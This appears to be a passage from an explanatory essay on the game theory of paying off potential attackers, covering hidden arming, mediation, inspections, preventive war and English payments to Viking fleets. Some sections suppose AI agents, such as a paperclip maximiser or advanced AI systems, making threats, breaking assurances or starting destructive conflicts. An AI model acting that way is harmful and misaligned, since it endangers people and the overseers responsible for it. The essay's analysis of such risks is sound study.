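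In *Why can't we be friends?*, a follow-up with non-binding payments, Kimbrough and Sheremeta (2014) let students earn the role of payer by doing well in a general knowledge quiz. Pairs were 44 per cent more likely to avoid a fight than when the experimenters assigned the roles at random, partly because payers who had earned their role kept making larger offers. But when a recipient fought anyway, these payers retaliated by spending more, which offset the benefit of fewer fights.

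In both experiments, the players could make a deal before spending anything on the fight. Kimbrough and Sheremeta warn that their model's results may change if players arm first and bargain afterwards, or if fighting destroys part of the prize. People in a dispute don't always bargain first. Most legal disputes end in a settlement, but Kimbrough and Sheremeta point out that most settlements happen close to the trial date, by which time both sides have presumably paid their lawyers for much of the work.

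## Hidden strength and bluff

In most of the examples so far, the payer could see what the recipient had built. If the payer can't see this, an unarmed recipient can claim to have an army and ask for the payment an armed one would get. The payer must then either pay without knowing whether the army exists, or refuse and risk having to fight it.

### Paying for an army that may not exist

*Third Party Intervention and Strategic Militarization* (Meirowitz, Morelli and colleagues, 2019) models a dispute in which the recipient first decides whether to build an army. The payer doesn't see this decision before making a take-it-or-leave-it offer. If the recipient rejects the offer, the two fight.

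The army from the earlier examples fits this model. The prize is 100 units, and a fight leaves 80 of them. Suppose the army costs 10. An unarmed recipient is certain to lose a fight, so it accepts any offer, even zero. An armed one has a one in four chance of winning, which makes a fight worth 20 units to it, so it accepts any offer of at least 20.

If the payer always offered 20, the recipient would do better not to build the army, because it would collect the same 20 and save 10. But if the payer expected an unarmed recipient, it would offer nothing, and the recipient would then gain by arming.

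In the only equilibrium, both sides choose at random. The recipient arms half the time, and the payer offers 20 half the time and nothing otherwise. An unarmed recipient therefore gets 10 on average, the same as an armed one gets after what it spends on its army. The payer keeps 80 if it offers 20. If it offers nothing, it keeps 100 against an unarmed recipient and an expected 60 from fighting an armed one, so it also averages 80. War breaks out when an armed recipient is offered nothing, which happens a quarter of the time.

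If the payer could see the army, it would offer 20 to an armed recipient and nothing to an unarmed one. The recipient would always arm, and the two would never fight. The payer would end up with 80 and the recipient with 10, the same as under secrecy. The waste is 10 units either way, but under secrecy half of it comes from war instead of arms. Secrecy is therefore worse for anyone who minds war for reasons beyond the loss of the prize.

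### Why secret arms rule out certain peace

*Dispute Resolution Institutions and Strategic Militarization* (Meirowitz, Morelli and colleagues, 2019) argues that no equilibrium can combine secret arming with certain peace, so the risk of war in this example isn't peculiar to the numbers chosen. If two sides were sure they would never fight, each could save the cost of arming and its opponent would treat it no differently, so neither would arm. But if neither had arms, each would have a reason to build some secretly, provided the arms cost less than they could win. So some sides must arm, and some of those must fight.

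This argument does not apply to deterrence, which depends on arms that the other side can see. Meirowitz and colleagues cite the film *Dr. Strangelove*, whose title character complains that a doomsday machine is pointless if its owner keeps it secret. They also list real attempts to look stronger. Soviet jets carried fake missiles in parades, Serbs put cardboard tanks in their towns during NATO air strikes, and claims about the Reagan administration's Star Wars missile defence programme greatly exaggerated its prospects.

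### Peace talks that lead to more war

In the same paper's main model, both sides can arm. Each secretly chooses whether to stay weak or pay k to become strong. They then simultaneously demand shares of a prize worth 1. If the demands are compatible, each side gets what it asked for plus half of anything left over. Otherwise they fight, and the war shrinks the prize to v. Two equally strong sides have an even chance of winning, while a strong side beats a weak one with probability p.

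A strong side has to decide whether to accept an equal split or risk a fight. Against a weak opponent, fighting brings it pv instead of ½. Against a strong one, it brings only v/2. The ratio of the benefit of war to its cost is therefore

(pv − ½)/(½ − v/2)

Suppose a war leaves 80 per cent of the prize and a strong side beats a weak one nine times out of ten, so v = 0.8 and p = 0.9. If the prize is 100 units, a strong side can expect 72 from fighting a weak one, 22 more than from an equal split. It can expect 40 from fighting another strong side, 10 less than from an equal split. A strong side will therefore accept an equal split only if its opponent is at least 22/10, or 2.2, times as likely to be strong as weak, which means the chance that the opponent is strong must be at least about 69 per cent.

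If the chance is between about 52 and 69 per cent, strong sides demand 72 and weak sides demand 28. Two weak sides split what neither claimed and end up with 50 each. A weak side gives way to a strong one, and two strong sides fight.

How often sides arm depends on what arms cost. If the two sides settle, arming gains a side 22 units, raising its share from 50 to 72 against a weak opponent and from 28 to 50 against a strong one. If two strong sides fight, each can expect 40 instead of 50, so the gain from arming falls by 10. If arms cost 16 units, arming breaks even when an armed side has a 60 per cent chance of ending up in a fight, since 22 − 0.6 × 10 = 16. Without talks, strong sides always fight each other, so each side arms with a probability of 60 per cent. Both are therefore strong, and go to war, 36 per cent of the time.

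Suppose the two sides can talk before making their demands. Each tells the other whether it is strong or weak, and neither can check the other's claim. If both say they are strong, they know a fight would be bad for both, so they sometimes agree to an equal split. They can't always do so, because weak sides would then gain too much by claiming to be strong.

If talks settle one in ten disputes between strong sides, the chance of war falls from 36 to about 32 per cent, if neither side becomes more or less likely to arm. But an armed side's chance of a fight also falls, from 60 to 54 per cent, so arming now brings 16.6 units and still costs 16. More sides therefore arm, until the chance of a fight is back at 60 per cent. Each side then arms with a probability of about 67 per cent, and the talks have raised the chance of war from 36 to 40 per cent.

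Meirowitz and colleagues prove that this happens whenever talks make peace more likely for a given level of arms, the ratio is at least 1, and the cost of arming is neither too high nor too low. In this example, that means a cost between about 15.1 and 16.8 units, a narrow range. Although the proof doesn't show that talks usually backfire, it does show that their success in existing disputes is weak evidence of their overall effect, because the prospect of talks may have led the sides to arm in the first place.

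### A mediator who keeps secrets

The same paper also describes mediation that reduces both arming and war, based on an idea of the economist Roger Myerson. The mediator has no money, army or independent information. Each side privately tells the mediator whether it is strong or weak. The mediator then either proposes a settlement or walks out and leaves the sides to fight.

With the same numbers, the best mediator proposes an equal split when both sides are weak. If one side is strong and the other weak, the mediator usually proposes a 72–28 split, but proposes an equal split about 5 per cent of the time. If both are strong, the mediator proposes an equal split about 8 per cent of the time and otherwise walks out.

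A strong side that receives an equal offer can't tell whether its opponent is strong. The chance that the opponent is strong is about 69 per cent, just high enough for the strong side to accept. It would reject the same offer if it knew its opponent was weak. By not revealing the opponent's strength, the mediator gets some weak sides a better deal, while strong sides still do no better on average than they would by fighting. This makes staying weak more attractive, so fewer sides arm.

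| | Chance that each side arms | Chance of war | Each side nets on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| No talks | 60% | 36% | 36.8 |
| Direct talks, if arming stayed the same | 60% | 32% | 37.2 |
| Direct talks, once arming adjusts | 67% | 40% | 35.3 |
| Mediator | 55% | 27% | 38.5 |

The gain is modest, since each side would have 50 units if neither armed. But the mediator doesn't need a mandate to discourage arming. Meirowitz and colleagues show that an institution designed to discourage arming could do no better without money or privileged information. To keep weak sides honest, the mediator rewards pretending to be strong as little as possible, which also reduces the reward for becoming strong.

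The mediator must, however, be prepared to walk out and let a war happen. If two sides that both claimed to be strong could always count on a settlement, weak sides would pretend to be strong. An experienced mediator at the Council of Europe told the researchers that mediators understand the importance of being able to credibly threaten to quit.

*Mediation and Peace* (Hörner, Morelli and Squintani, 2015) finds that when strengths are already fixed, a mediator of this kind prevents conflict as well as an arbitrator who can enforce decisions. The mediator's advantage over direct talks disappears if each side is hiding how much it would lose in a war, because keeping one side guessing about the other then achieves nothing. A recipient that hides its chance of winning may therefore be easier to mediate with than one that hides how little it has to lose.

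Casella, Friedman and Perez Archila (2020), in *Mediating Conflict in the Lab*, tested the theory with pairs of people who had to divide a resource. Each person privately knew whether they were strong or weak. Some pairs sent messages directly to each other, while others reported to a computer that followed the best mediation programme, which the experimenters had explained to them. People were more willing to admit weakness to the computer than to each other, as the theory predicts, but mediated pairs were no more likely to reach peace.

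One reason is that the best outcome depends on nearly perfect honesty. In the example above, a strong side that receives an equal offer gains nothing by accepting it instead of fighting. If even a few weak sides pretend to be strong, an equal offer is more likely to come from a weak opponent, so the strong side should reject it. The rules also allow several equilibria, some with much more lying and fighting than others. Most people in the experiment lost little by departing from the best strategy, so they had little reason to correct themselves, but together their departures caused many more conflicts.

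Casella and colleagues therefore urge caution about the claim that mediation avoids the arming problem. Their experiment assigned participants their strengths, so it did not test whether mediation reduces arming. A paperclip maximiser would probably calculate better than them, but it would still have to expect the same equilibrium as its opponent, and both would have to trust the mediator to keep their secrets.

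### Inspections, dearer arms and aid

Besides mediating, outsiders can inspect weapons, make arms more expensive or help one side in a war. *Third Party Intervention and Strategic Militarization* examines how each intervention affects a dispute if both sides expect it.

If an inspector has a one in four chance of finding out whether the recipient in the one-sided example has built the army, and announces the result, the chance of war falls from 25 to 12.5 per cent. An unarmed recipient gets nothing if the inspector exposes it, so the payer can make the high offer more often after an inconclusive inspection without making bluffing more attractive. The payer keeps 82.5 units on average instead of 80, and the recipient still nets 10.

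Better inspections help the payer only up to a point. As their success rate rises towards one half, the chance of war falls to zero and the amount the payer keeps rises to 85 on average. Above one half, bluffing fails too often to be worthwhile, so the recipient always builds the army. There is still no war, but the payer pays 20 every time and again keeps only 80.

Making arms more expensive can increase the risk of war. If the army costs 15 units instead of 10, the recipient still arms half the time, but the payer makes the low offer 75 per cent of the time instead of 50, and the chance of war rises to 37.5 per cent. This happens because a recipient that sometimes arms must do equally well armed or unarmed. Arming now nets only 5 units, so the payer must make low offers more often to bring the unarmed recipient's average down to 5 as well. Armed recipients then receive more low offers too,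 which raises the risk of war. If the cost rises above 20, the recipient stops arming and the risk disappears. An embargo that raises the cost but leaves it below 20 could therefore make war more likely.

Meirowitz and colleagues suggest that discounted American arms sales to Taiwan may be a force for peace for this reason. The example is doubtful because those sales are public, and the model is about arms the other side cannot see.

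Aid that makes wars less destructive can make them more likely. If a fight with an armed recipient left 90 units instead of 80, the recipient would arm 69 per cent of the time and the chance of war would rise to 31 per cent. This bears on the "responsibility to protect", the principle that outsiders should protect people from atrocities, which United Nations members endorsed in 2005. The political scientist Alan Kuperman has argued that the expectation of Western help encouraged armed challenges in the former Yugoslavia. Others disagree, expecting outside help to change mainly the terms of settlements rather than the chance of war.

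The type of aid matters too. If military advisers helped only an armed recipient, raising its chance of winning from 25 to 40 per cent, the chance of war would fall to 19 per cent. An armed recipient would net 22 units instead of 10. An unarmed recipient must again do equally well, so the payer would make the low offer about 31 per cent of the time instead of 50. But the high offer would rise from 20 units to 32, so the payer would be worse off despite the lower chance of war.

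### Proving a secret advantage

The LessWrong advocate wanted the payer to promise more if a secret advantage passed an agreed check, but critics replied that revealing the advantage might destroy it.

If recipients can prove their strength without giving anything up, the payer may not need to promise anything. It can assume that any recipient that doesn't do so is weak. The strongest recipients will then prove their strength to avoid a low offer. The strongest of those that remain now have nothing to gain from silence, so they do the same, and so on down to the weakest. Economists call this *unravelling*, and Clifton and colleagues point out that it can remove the uncertainty that leads to war.

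The critics' objection applies when the proof also reveals something else. *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* (DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2023) gives the example of a country that could let inspectors assess its army, but doing so would also show them a weak point. Its rival knows the weak point is in one of two places and won't risk a sneak attack without knowing which.

In the one-sided example, suppose the payer thinks there is a one in three chance that the recipient already has an army. An armed recipient that admitted inspectors could collect 20 units but would then lose 8 to a sneak attack on its weak point, so it does better to keep them out and fight, which is worth 20. The payer does better to offer nothing, which leaves it with about 87 units on average, than to pay 20 whether or not the recipient is armed, which leaves it with 80. The two therefore fight whenever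 the recipient is armed, even though it could have proved its strength.

*Conditional disclosure* solves this problem. The recipient reveals its secrets only if the payer has already committed to pay for the army and not to attack the weak point. An armed recipient then gets 20 without a fight, and the payer keeps 80 instead of the 60 it could expect from war. DiGiovanni and Clifton prove that agents who can make such commitments always have an equilibrium in which they waste nothing. In their model, both sides choose their commitments simultaneously, so a recipient doesn't have to reveal a secret before the payer has promised anything.

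This answers the critics well if the payer's promise is binding, but the model takes each side's strength as given. If the recipient can still decide whether to build the army, reliable proof has the same effect as making the army visible. The recipient spends 10 units on the army, proves that it exists and collects 20. The advocate's proposal would therefore stop the recipient from bluffing but reward it for arming, which was the sceptic's original complaint. To avoid the spending on the army as well, the two sides would have to settle before the recipient built anything.

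### What mutual inspection can settle

The LessWrong critics also worried that a payer would expose its secrets if it showed its source code to prove it would keep its promise. One concluded that the two sides would need to share everything with a neutral arbiter and practically have to merge before they could start bargaining.

DiGiovanni and Clifton propose a way for agents to read each other's code while limiting what they reveal. Each agent puts a copy of itself in a secure box, where the copies can read each other's full code but can't act on the outside world. The copies report only what the agents' commitments allow. If a copy tries to pass on anything else, the box deletes its contents. An agent might also keep its strategy and its private information in separate parts of its code, and show only the part that governs its strategy.

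The agents can trust the box less than they would have to trust an arbiter, because it doesn't need to judge the dispute. But both must be sure that the box has no leaks, and that the code inside it is the same code that controls the agents outside. If one agent's secret advantage is a way to break into secure systems, the box is a poor place to check it.

The commitments are also hard to write. If each program decides whether to cooperate by simulating the other, the simulations can go on forever. DiGiovanni and Clifton avoid this by having the programs occasionally cooperate without checking, which gives cheats a small chance to exploit them. They say that neither present AI systems nor human institutions have the transparency their method requires. *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* (2025) similarly objects that revealing strategies or source code may be impractical and that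 agents' commitments may be incompatible.

Clifton and colleagues think that highly capable AI systems might overcome many of these difficulties, but give several reasons why they could still fight. Early systems may be able to start a destructive conflict before they can inspect each other or design more transparent successors. Designing such successors may also take time, and an agent that stops to do it could fall behind its rivals. Some facts may also be too complicated to prove. If a civilisation's willingness to fight depends on a great many details, an opponent might have to run simulations that need a lot of computing power to discover it, and might still doubt that it had seen the right details.

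Better inspection would not solve the problem of incompatible commitments either. A payer might bind itself never to give more than 10 units while the recipient binds itself never to accept less than 20. If each does this before learning of the other's commitment, they will fight even if they can read each other's code perfectly afterwards. Clifton and colleagues suggest that agents could commit in advance to a second bargaining procedure in case their first commitments clash, and to a third in case the second fails.

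They also warn that partial improvements could make matters worse. An agent that gets better at committing itself in advance may make more threats, and some opponents won't give in. A paperclip maximiser that could prove it would carry out a threat, but couldn't tell whether the payer had already committed to refuse, might be more dangerous than one whose threats nobody believed.

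## Payments that strengthen the recipient

In an earlier example, the recipient took 7.5 units and then armed, but it turned the units into paperclips and built its weapons from other resources, so the payment did not make it stronger. A recipient can also use a payment of land, metal or money to improve its chances in a fight, and then ask for more. A payer that expects to bargain with the same recipient every year therefore has to consider how each payment will affect what the recipient can demand next time.

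### Conceding territory year after year

Fearon (1996), in *Bargaining Over Objects that Influence Future Bargaining Power*, models two states that redivide territory each period. One state proposes a division, and the other accepts it or goes to war. War permanently eliminates the loser. Each side's chance of winning depends on how much territory it held in the previous period, and neither can commit to limiting its later demands.

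Suppose the territory yields 100 units of income a year, and the payer proposes how to divide it. Each side values next year's income half as much as this year's, so holding all the territory permanently is worth 200 units today. A war would cost each side 10 units. With almost no territory, the recipient would have a 25 per cent chance of winning, and each unit of territory it holds adds half a percentage point.

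The recipient starts with 13 units, which gives it a 31.5 per cent chance of winning a war. War is worth 53 to it (31.5 per cent of 200, less 10), while 13 units a year are worth only 26. If the payer raises the recipient's share to 22, the recipient gets 22 this year and begins next year with a 36 per cent chance of winning. War would then be worth 62, or 31 today. Since 22 and 31 add up to 53, the recipient accepts. But the payment makes it stronger, so the payer has to concede more the following year.

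The table compares this path with one where territory matters more in a fight. On the second path, the sides are evenly matched at 50 units each, and each further unit raises a side's chance of winning by two percentage points until victory is certain.

| | Half a point per unit: recipient's share | Its chance of winning | Two points per unit: recipient's share | Its chance of winning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
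| Start | 13 | 31.5% | 64 | 78% |
| Year 1 | 22 | 36% | 67 | 84% |
| Year 2 | 28 | 39% | 71 | 92% |
| Year 3 | 32 | 41% | 79 | 100% |
| Year 4 | 34.7 | 42.3% | 95 | 100% |
| Long run | 40 | 45% | 95 | 100% |

On the first path, the concessions shrink and the recipient's share settles at 40. A division is stable if the recipient would do equally well by keeping its share for ever or by fighting with the strength that share gives it:

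r = q(r) − (1 − δ)c

Here r is the recipient's share, q(r) is its chance of winning with that share, δ is the weight it puts on next year's income, and c is its cost of war as a fraction of a year's income. In the example, 0.40 = 0.45 − 0.5 × 0.1.

On the second path, the payer ends up with 5 units. A share of 55 for the recipient also satisfies the condition in this case, but it is unstable. The payer has to keep conceding if the recipient has slightly more than 55, and can take territory from it every year until it has none if it has slightly less.

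The paths differ because a concession both satisfies the recipient and strengthens it. Each extra unit of territory gives the recipient one more unit of income a year. On the first path, the extra territory raises what the recipient could expect from a war by only half a unit a year, so the recipient becomes easier to satisfy as it grows. On the second path, the increase is two units a year, so the recipient becomes harder to satisfy. Fearon finds the same two patterns under almost any bargaining procedure that lets either side fight instead of accepting a division.

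Conceding is nevertheless the payer's best choice on both paths. On the first, its remaining income is worth 147 units today, compared with 127 from fighting at the start. On the second, it is worth 54, compared with 34. The payer loses nearly everything within four years, but it collects 33, 29 and 21 units in the first three, while a war would probably have eliminated it at once. Fearon proves that the two sides never fight in this model if small transfers of territory change their strength only slightly. More patient sides still concede, but more slowly.

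These figures count only income. A payer that also values its own survival might prefer a 22 per cent chance of winning to a comfortable decline.

### When one concession changes the odds

The third possible outcome is war, which can happen if a small concession makes the recipient much stronger. Suppose the recipient holds 30 units and has a 40 per cent chance of winning. War is worth 70 to it and its present share is worth only 60, so it wants more. A share of 35 units would be just enough, but the only land the payer can hand over includes a mountain pass, which would raise the recipient's chance of winning to 80 per cent.

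Once the recipient held the pass, it would insist on 75 units a year. The payer could then expect at most 70 this year and 25 a year afterwards, which together are worth 95 today. Fighting now is worth 110, so the payer fights. Both sides would have preferred a permanent 60–40 split to fighting, since it is worth 120 to the payer and 80 to the recipient, but the recipient can't commit to accepting 40 a year once it has the pass.

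Fearon suggests the Golan Heights, high ground on the border between Israel and Syria, as an example of territory with this kind of military value. War can also result if the sides can transfer territory only in large pieces, since each transfer then makes the recipient much stronger at once.

How large the jump must be to cause war depends partly on who makes the offers. In Powell's version of the model, from *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006), war destroys a fixed fraction of all future income. If both sides are very patient and the dissatisfied side makes the demands, even a small jump can lead to war. If the other side makes the offers, it keeps what both sides save by not fighting, so it can tolerate a larger jump. When a war would destroy 10 per cent of income, the jump then has to exceed about 11 percentage points.

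### Fighting before the balance shifts

A recipient may also grow stronger even without the payments, perhaps because its economy is growing faster than the payer's. Powell shows that this can cause a *preventive war*, in which the weakening side attacks while it still has the advantage.

Suppose a war would permanently destroy 20 of the 100 units of yearly income. The recipient has a 10 per cent chance of winning now and will have a 50 per cent chance next year. If the payer attacks now, it can expect 90 per cent of the remaining 80 units, or 72 a year. If it waits, the recipient could expect 40 a year from a war, so the payer will have to give it at least 40 and can keep no more than 60.

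The payer might keep all 100 units in the year before the shift, but that can't make up for losing 12 units in every later year if the payer values next year's income at more than 70 per cent of this year's.

For very patient sides, the payer is certain to prefer war if

Δ(1 − d) > d

where Δ is the increase in the recipient's chance of winning and d is the fraction of income that war destroys. The left side is what the payer loses through the shift, and the right side is what peace saves. Here the payer would lose 32 units a year and peace would save only 20. If the recipient's chance rose to only 30 per cent, the payer would lose 16 and would do better to wait.

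A permanent payment of 20 units a year would leave both sides better off than the war, with 80 for the payer instead of 72 and 20 for the recipient instead of 8. The recipient would gladly promise to accept it, but the payer knows that the recipient could get 40 next year.

The same reasoning applies to a recipient that stalls while it builds an army. In the earlier example, the army would raise the recipient's chance of winning from zero to 25 per cent, and a war would destroy 20 units. If these are now yearly figures, the payer would lose 20 units from the shift, as much as peace would save. A payer that could insist on giving the bare minimum next year would keep 80 units, as much as it could get by attacking now. It would also have this year's income, so it would wait.

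If the two expect to split the surplus equally, the recipient will get 30 next year and the payer will keep only 70. The payer then does better by attacking at once if it values next year's income at more than two thirds of this year's. So the prospect of a generous settlement next year can lead the payer to attack this year. The recipient would be safer if it could commit to asking for no more than 20.

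A growing recipient may have other ways to protect itself. It can limit its own future strength, as states often do by creating demilitarised zones or abandoning weapons programmes (Chadefaux 2011, *Bargaining over power*). It can also make itself less worth attacking. In a model of trade wars, a rising country may keep trade barriers it could remove, because they shrink the market its rival would win (Liu and Wen 2021, *Inefficient Peace or Preventive War?*). Both measures are wasteful, but they may waste less than a war.

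Powell's account also applies to the LessWrong sceptic's comparison with Hitler. In the 1930s Britain did not know what would satisfy Germany, and it made growing concessions partly to find out. After Germany occupied the rest of Czechoslovakia in March 1939, British leaders became more confident that they knew, and war became more likely. The Foreign Secretary, Lord Halifax, wrote that if Hitler really wanted to annex land in the east, "I don't see any way of accommodating him". On this reading, better information would not have prevented the war, because Britain was unwilling to concede what Germany wanted.

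### Patience and the cost of staying armed

Even if the balance of power is steady, a side may fight to escape the cost of maintaining it. In 1953 President Eisenhower wrote to his Secretary of State, John Foster Dulles, that he feared the cost of deterring the Soviet Union indefinitely would drive the United States either to war or to some form of dictatorship. He wondered whether the country might have a duty to start a war at the best moment. Powell quotes the letter as an example of a government that expected deterrence to work but doubted that it could afford it.

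An earlier example showed that patience can make a decisive war more attractive. *Conflict, Settlement, and the Shadow of the Future* (McBride and Skaperdas, 2009) tested this with 72 people at the University of California, Los Angeles. Each pair competed for 100 points a round, and each player had to pay 30 points for arms. If both chose to split the points, each netted 20 in every round. If either chose to fight, 30 points were destroyed and a random draw picked the winner. The winner then received all 100 points in every later round without paying for arms, and the loser received nothing.

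The experimenters varied how long the players could expect to continue.

| Chance of each further round | Expected points from splitting | Expected points from fighting |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 5 |
| 50% | 40 | 55 |
| 75% | 80 | 155 |

Players chose to fight significantly more often when further rounds were possible. Of the 72 participants, 39 fought more often in both of the longer versions than in the single-round version. Raising the chance of another round from 50 to 75 per cent made little difference in two of the three sessions.

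This seems to conflict with the familiar finding that people cooperate more when they expect to meet again, but that expectation helps when a cheated player can retaliate later, which the loser of a decisive fight can't do. The players also had no way to agree to disarm. They chose only once, and a decision to split committed both to paying for arms in every later round. The experiment therefore compares war with a permanently armed peace. Patient players might have found a disarmed peace much more attractive.

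A paperclip maximiser that values a paperclip made in a thousand years as much as one made today is about as patient as an agent can be, so having to spend on arms forever would matter a great deal to it.

### Preventive war in the laboratory

In *Preventive Wars*, Abbink, Dong and Huang (2022) had students at Nanjing Audit University bargain over 10 tokens in each of two stages. In each stage, a rising player offered a declining player a share, and the declining player accepted or fought. A fight in either stage cost both players 5 tokens, and the winner took all 20. In the basic version, the declining player had an 80 per cent chance of winning a fight in the first stage and only 30 per cent in the second.

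A declining player who fought at once could expect 11 tokens. The rising player could offer at most 10 in the first stage and had no reason to offer anything in the second, so theory predicts a fight every time. If the declining player's first-stage chance of winning is 70 per cent, fighting is worth only 9 tokens, which the rising player can match, so theory predicts peace.

| Version | Prediction | Fights in the first stage |
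|---|---|---|
| Basic | War | 56.6% |
| Smaller shift in power | Peace | 41.0% |
| Binding promise about the second stage | Peace | 44.3% |
| Players can chat first | War | 28.9% |
| Same partner in every round | War | 37.4% |
| Fighting costs 9 tokens | Peace | 26.8% |
| Fighting costs 1 token | War | 71.8% |

The differences are mostly in the predicted direction but much smaller than the theory implies. Binding promises helped less than one might expect, partly because rising players often promised too little. When they promised at least 11 tokens in total, 31.8 per cent of declining players fought, compared with 59.8 per cent when they promised less.

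Unenforceable chat between the players prevented more fights than binding promises did. Many pairs who chatted appear to have settled on splitting the 20 tokens equally. This is encouraging for diplomacy between people, but a paperclip maximiser would disregard its own assurances once its position had improved, so the version with binding promises is more relevant to it.

When fighting cost 9 tokens, first-stage fights almost disappeared in later rounds. Abbink and colleagues note the awkward implication that states can most easily raise the cost of fighting by building more destructive weapons.

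### Paying more to stop the growth

Many rapid shifts in power have ended peacefully. *Explaining peace during long and rapid power shifts* (Frendem, Joseph and Spaniel, 2025) offers an explanation using a model where the rising side has to pay for each increase in its strength. The weakening side could concede just enough each year to avoid a war while its rival keeps arming. Or it could offer a *grand bargain*, in which it makes a larger concession every year as long as the rival stops arming, and threatens war if the rival continues.

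The rival may accept because the larger concession, plus what it saves on arms, is worth more than further growth. The weakening side may prefer this to making minimal concessions, since those would have to compensate the rival for its spending on arms. If the rival could fight today and then stop spending, it will want compensation for staying at peace and continuing to arm. Over many years, that compensation can exceed the cost of a war, even if power shifts slowly.

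This suggests a way to deal with a recipient that takes a payment and then asks for another, but it works only if the threat of war is believable. By the time the payer discovers that the recipient has resumed arming, the recipient is already somewhat stronger, but the payer will still want to fight if it expects many further increases in strength. If the recipient could finish arming in a single step, a war afterwards would not prevent any further arming, so the threat would not be believable.

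Frendem and colleagues apply the model to the rivalry between Britain and Russia in Central Asia. Britain made limited concessions in 1873, 1885 and 1895, each over a particular dispute. Around 1900, new Russian railways led British officials to expect much faster Russian expansion. In 1907 the two governments reached a far broader agreement covering Afghanistan, Tibet and Persia. British leaders had also seriously considered war, which fits the model's prediction that grand bargains and preventive wars become attractive under the same conditions. The model can't predict which a government will choose.

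### English payments to Viking fleets

The best-known series of rising payments comes from England, whose kings repeatedly paid Scandinavian armies to stop raiding. The *Anglo-Saxon Chronicle*, a set of annals compiled in English religious houses, records these sums:

| Year | Payment |
|---|---|
| 991 | £10,000 |
| 994 | £16,000 |
| 1002 | £24,000 |
| 1007 | £36,000 |
| 1012 | £48,000 |
| 1014 | £21,000 |
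| 1018 | £82,500, including £10,500 from London |

The manuscripts give different figures for some of these amounts, and the historians M. K. Lawson and John Gillingham have disputed whether the largest are credible. If the figures are roughly right, the payments grew about eightfold in 27 years.

English silver could pay Viking crews, and news of it may have attracted other claimants. But this does not necessarily mean that each payment financed the next attack, because the recipients changed. Olaf Tryggvason, one of the leaders paid in 994, promised never to return to England as an enemy, and according to the *Chronicle* he kept his word. Later armies had other leaders and may have been larger for reasons unrelated to English silver, and a larger army could demand more whether or not England had paid the previous one.

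English policy also changed in other ways. In November 1002, months after the third payment, King Æthelred ordered a massacre of Danes living in England, which may have helped to provoke the attacks that followed. The payment of 1018 was hardly a payment for peace, since the Danish king Cnut had already conquered England and was taxing it to pay off his own forces.

Rising payments therefore do not show that paying caused the rise. Showing that would require knowing how strong the fleets would have become if England had refused to pay. Even if the payments did strengthen the fleets, refusing might have been worse for England, as it is for the payer on both paths in Fearon's model. The payments may have bought time that England then used badly.

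### Payments that add less to power

A payer can reduce the danger by spreading out its payments and stopping them if the recipient arms. In the earlier example, an unarmed recipient could spend 5 units on weapons and collect 10, so it would take an early payment of 7.5 and then arm. Suppose the payer instead gives it 1.5 units every year while it stays unarmed, and both sides value next year's income at 80 per cent of this year's. The payments are again worth 7.5 in total. After each one, the payments still to come are worth 6, while arming would gain the recipient only 5 after the cost of weapons, so it does not arm.

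The payer has no reason to stop paying either. If it did, the recipient would arm and collect 10, which is more than the remaining payments are worth. Neither side needs a binding agreement if the payer would notice any arming and the recipient would have time to arm if the payer broke the deal.

The instalments must have no fixed end, because as a final payment approached, the remaining ones would be worth less than 5 and the recipient would arm. The recipient must also be patient. If it valued next year's income at less than two thirds of this year's, it would rather arm at once. Patience can therefore favour peace if the two sides can agree to remain unarmed, although it favours war when the alternative to war is to pay for arms for ever.

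The form of the payment also matters. If the instalments arrive as metal that halves the cost of weapons, the recipient will do best to build twice as much damage capacity as before, spending 10 units and collecting 20. Its net gain from arming will rise from 5 units to 10, so it will break the deal. Paying in goods that are useless in a fight avoids this, and could also have prevented the war over the mountain pass. The payer could have kept the pass and given the recipient 5 units' worth of such goods a year, enough to satisfy it. The payer would then have had 65 units a year, worth 130 today, instead of the 110 it could expect from fighting.

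Paying in harmless goods can cost the payer as much as paying in land. On the second path in the table, the payer could have satisfied the recipient with 9 units' worth of harmless goods a year and kept 27 units of income every year. By paying in land, it kept 33, 29 and 21 units in the first three years and 5 a year after that. Both income streams are worth 54 units today, because the recipient accepts less at first when the payment will also make it stronger. The payer gains from using harmless goods if it cares more about later years than these figures assume, as a payer worried about its survival would.

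Fearon compares territory that adds military strength with territory that does not. Suppose each unit of territory raises a side's chance of winning a war by one percentage point, a war would cost the side receiving the offers 10 units, and both sides value next year's income at 90 per cent of this year's. The side making the offers can then gain only 0.1 units a year. If the territory had no military value, that side could gain a full unit at once and nothing more afterwards. Conceding goods with no military value therefore tends to mean a larger payment now and fewer demands later.

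Few goods are completely harmless to give, since a government that receives food can spend more of its own money on soldiers. A paperclip maximiser may be easier to pay safely. Each additional paperclip is worth as much to it as the last, so a gift of paperclips gives it no new reason to turn its own metal into weapons. It also doesn't need to possess the paperclips, because it cares only how many exist. The payer could make them, store them on its own territory and melt them down if the recipient armed. The payer might melt them anyway, but the recipient could then respond by arming, which gives the payer a reason to leave them alone.

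## Refusing to pay

In the one-sided example, the recipient builds fortifications that could do 20 units of damage. It spends 5 units on them only because it expects to collect 10 in return. If it knows that the payer never pays and always attacks, it does not build them, and the payer keeps all 100 units. The payer would keep only 90 by paying after the recipient arms, or 92.5 through an early deal.

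Refusing to pay leaves the payer worse off if the recipient arms anyway, because the payer then loses 20 units in a fight instead of paying 10. If the recipient arms with probability r despite the policy, a payer that refuses loses 20r units on average, which is less than 10 only if r is below one half. A recipient might arm anyway because it fears another enemy, or because it has not heard of the policy or doesn't believe it.

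The threshold depends on how the two sides would otherwise split the surplus. If the recipient would get a quarter of it, refusal is better only when r is below a quarter. A payer that can settle by giving up a small share of the surplus has less to gain from refusing.

A payer that sometimes gives in loses most of the benefit of refusing. If the recipient expects payment half the time and a fight otherwise, it builds 10 units of damage capacity. The payer then pays 5 half the time and suffers 10 units of damage the other half, so it loses 7.5 on average, three quarters of what it would lose by always paying.

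### Arms that are worth building anyway

Fortifications that cannot save the recipient are useless to it if the payer always fights. But an army might win. The army from the earlier examples costs 10 units and makes a fight worth 20 to the recipient, so the recipient builds it whatever the payer's policy.

| Payer's policy towards an armed recipient | Result | Recipient nets | Payer keeps |
|---|---|---|---|
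| Never pay | Fight | 10 on average | 60 on average |
| Pay only what a fight is worth to the recipient | Payment of 20 | 10 | 80 |
| Split the surplus equally | Payment of 30 | 20 | 70 |

Here, refusing is the worst policy for the payer because it causes a war without preventing any arming. The middle policy gives the recipient no more than refusal does, and saves the payer 20 units. A payer that wants to discourage arming should therefore refuse to pay for the damage a recipient could do, but may still want to pay for the recipient's chance of winning.

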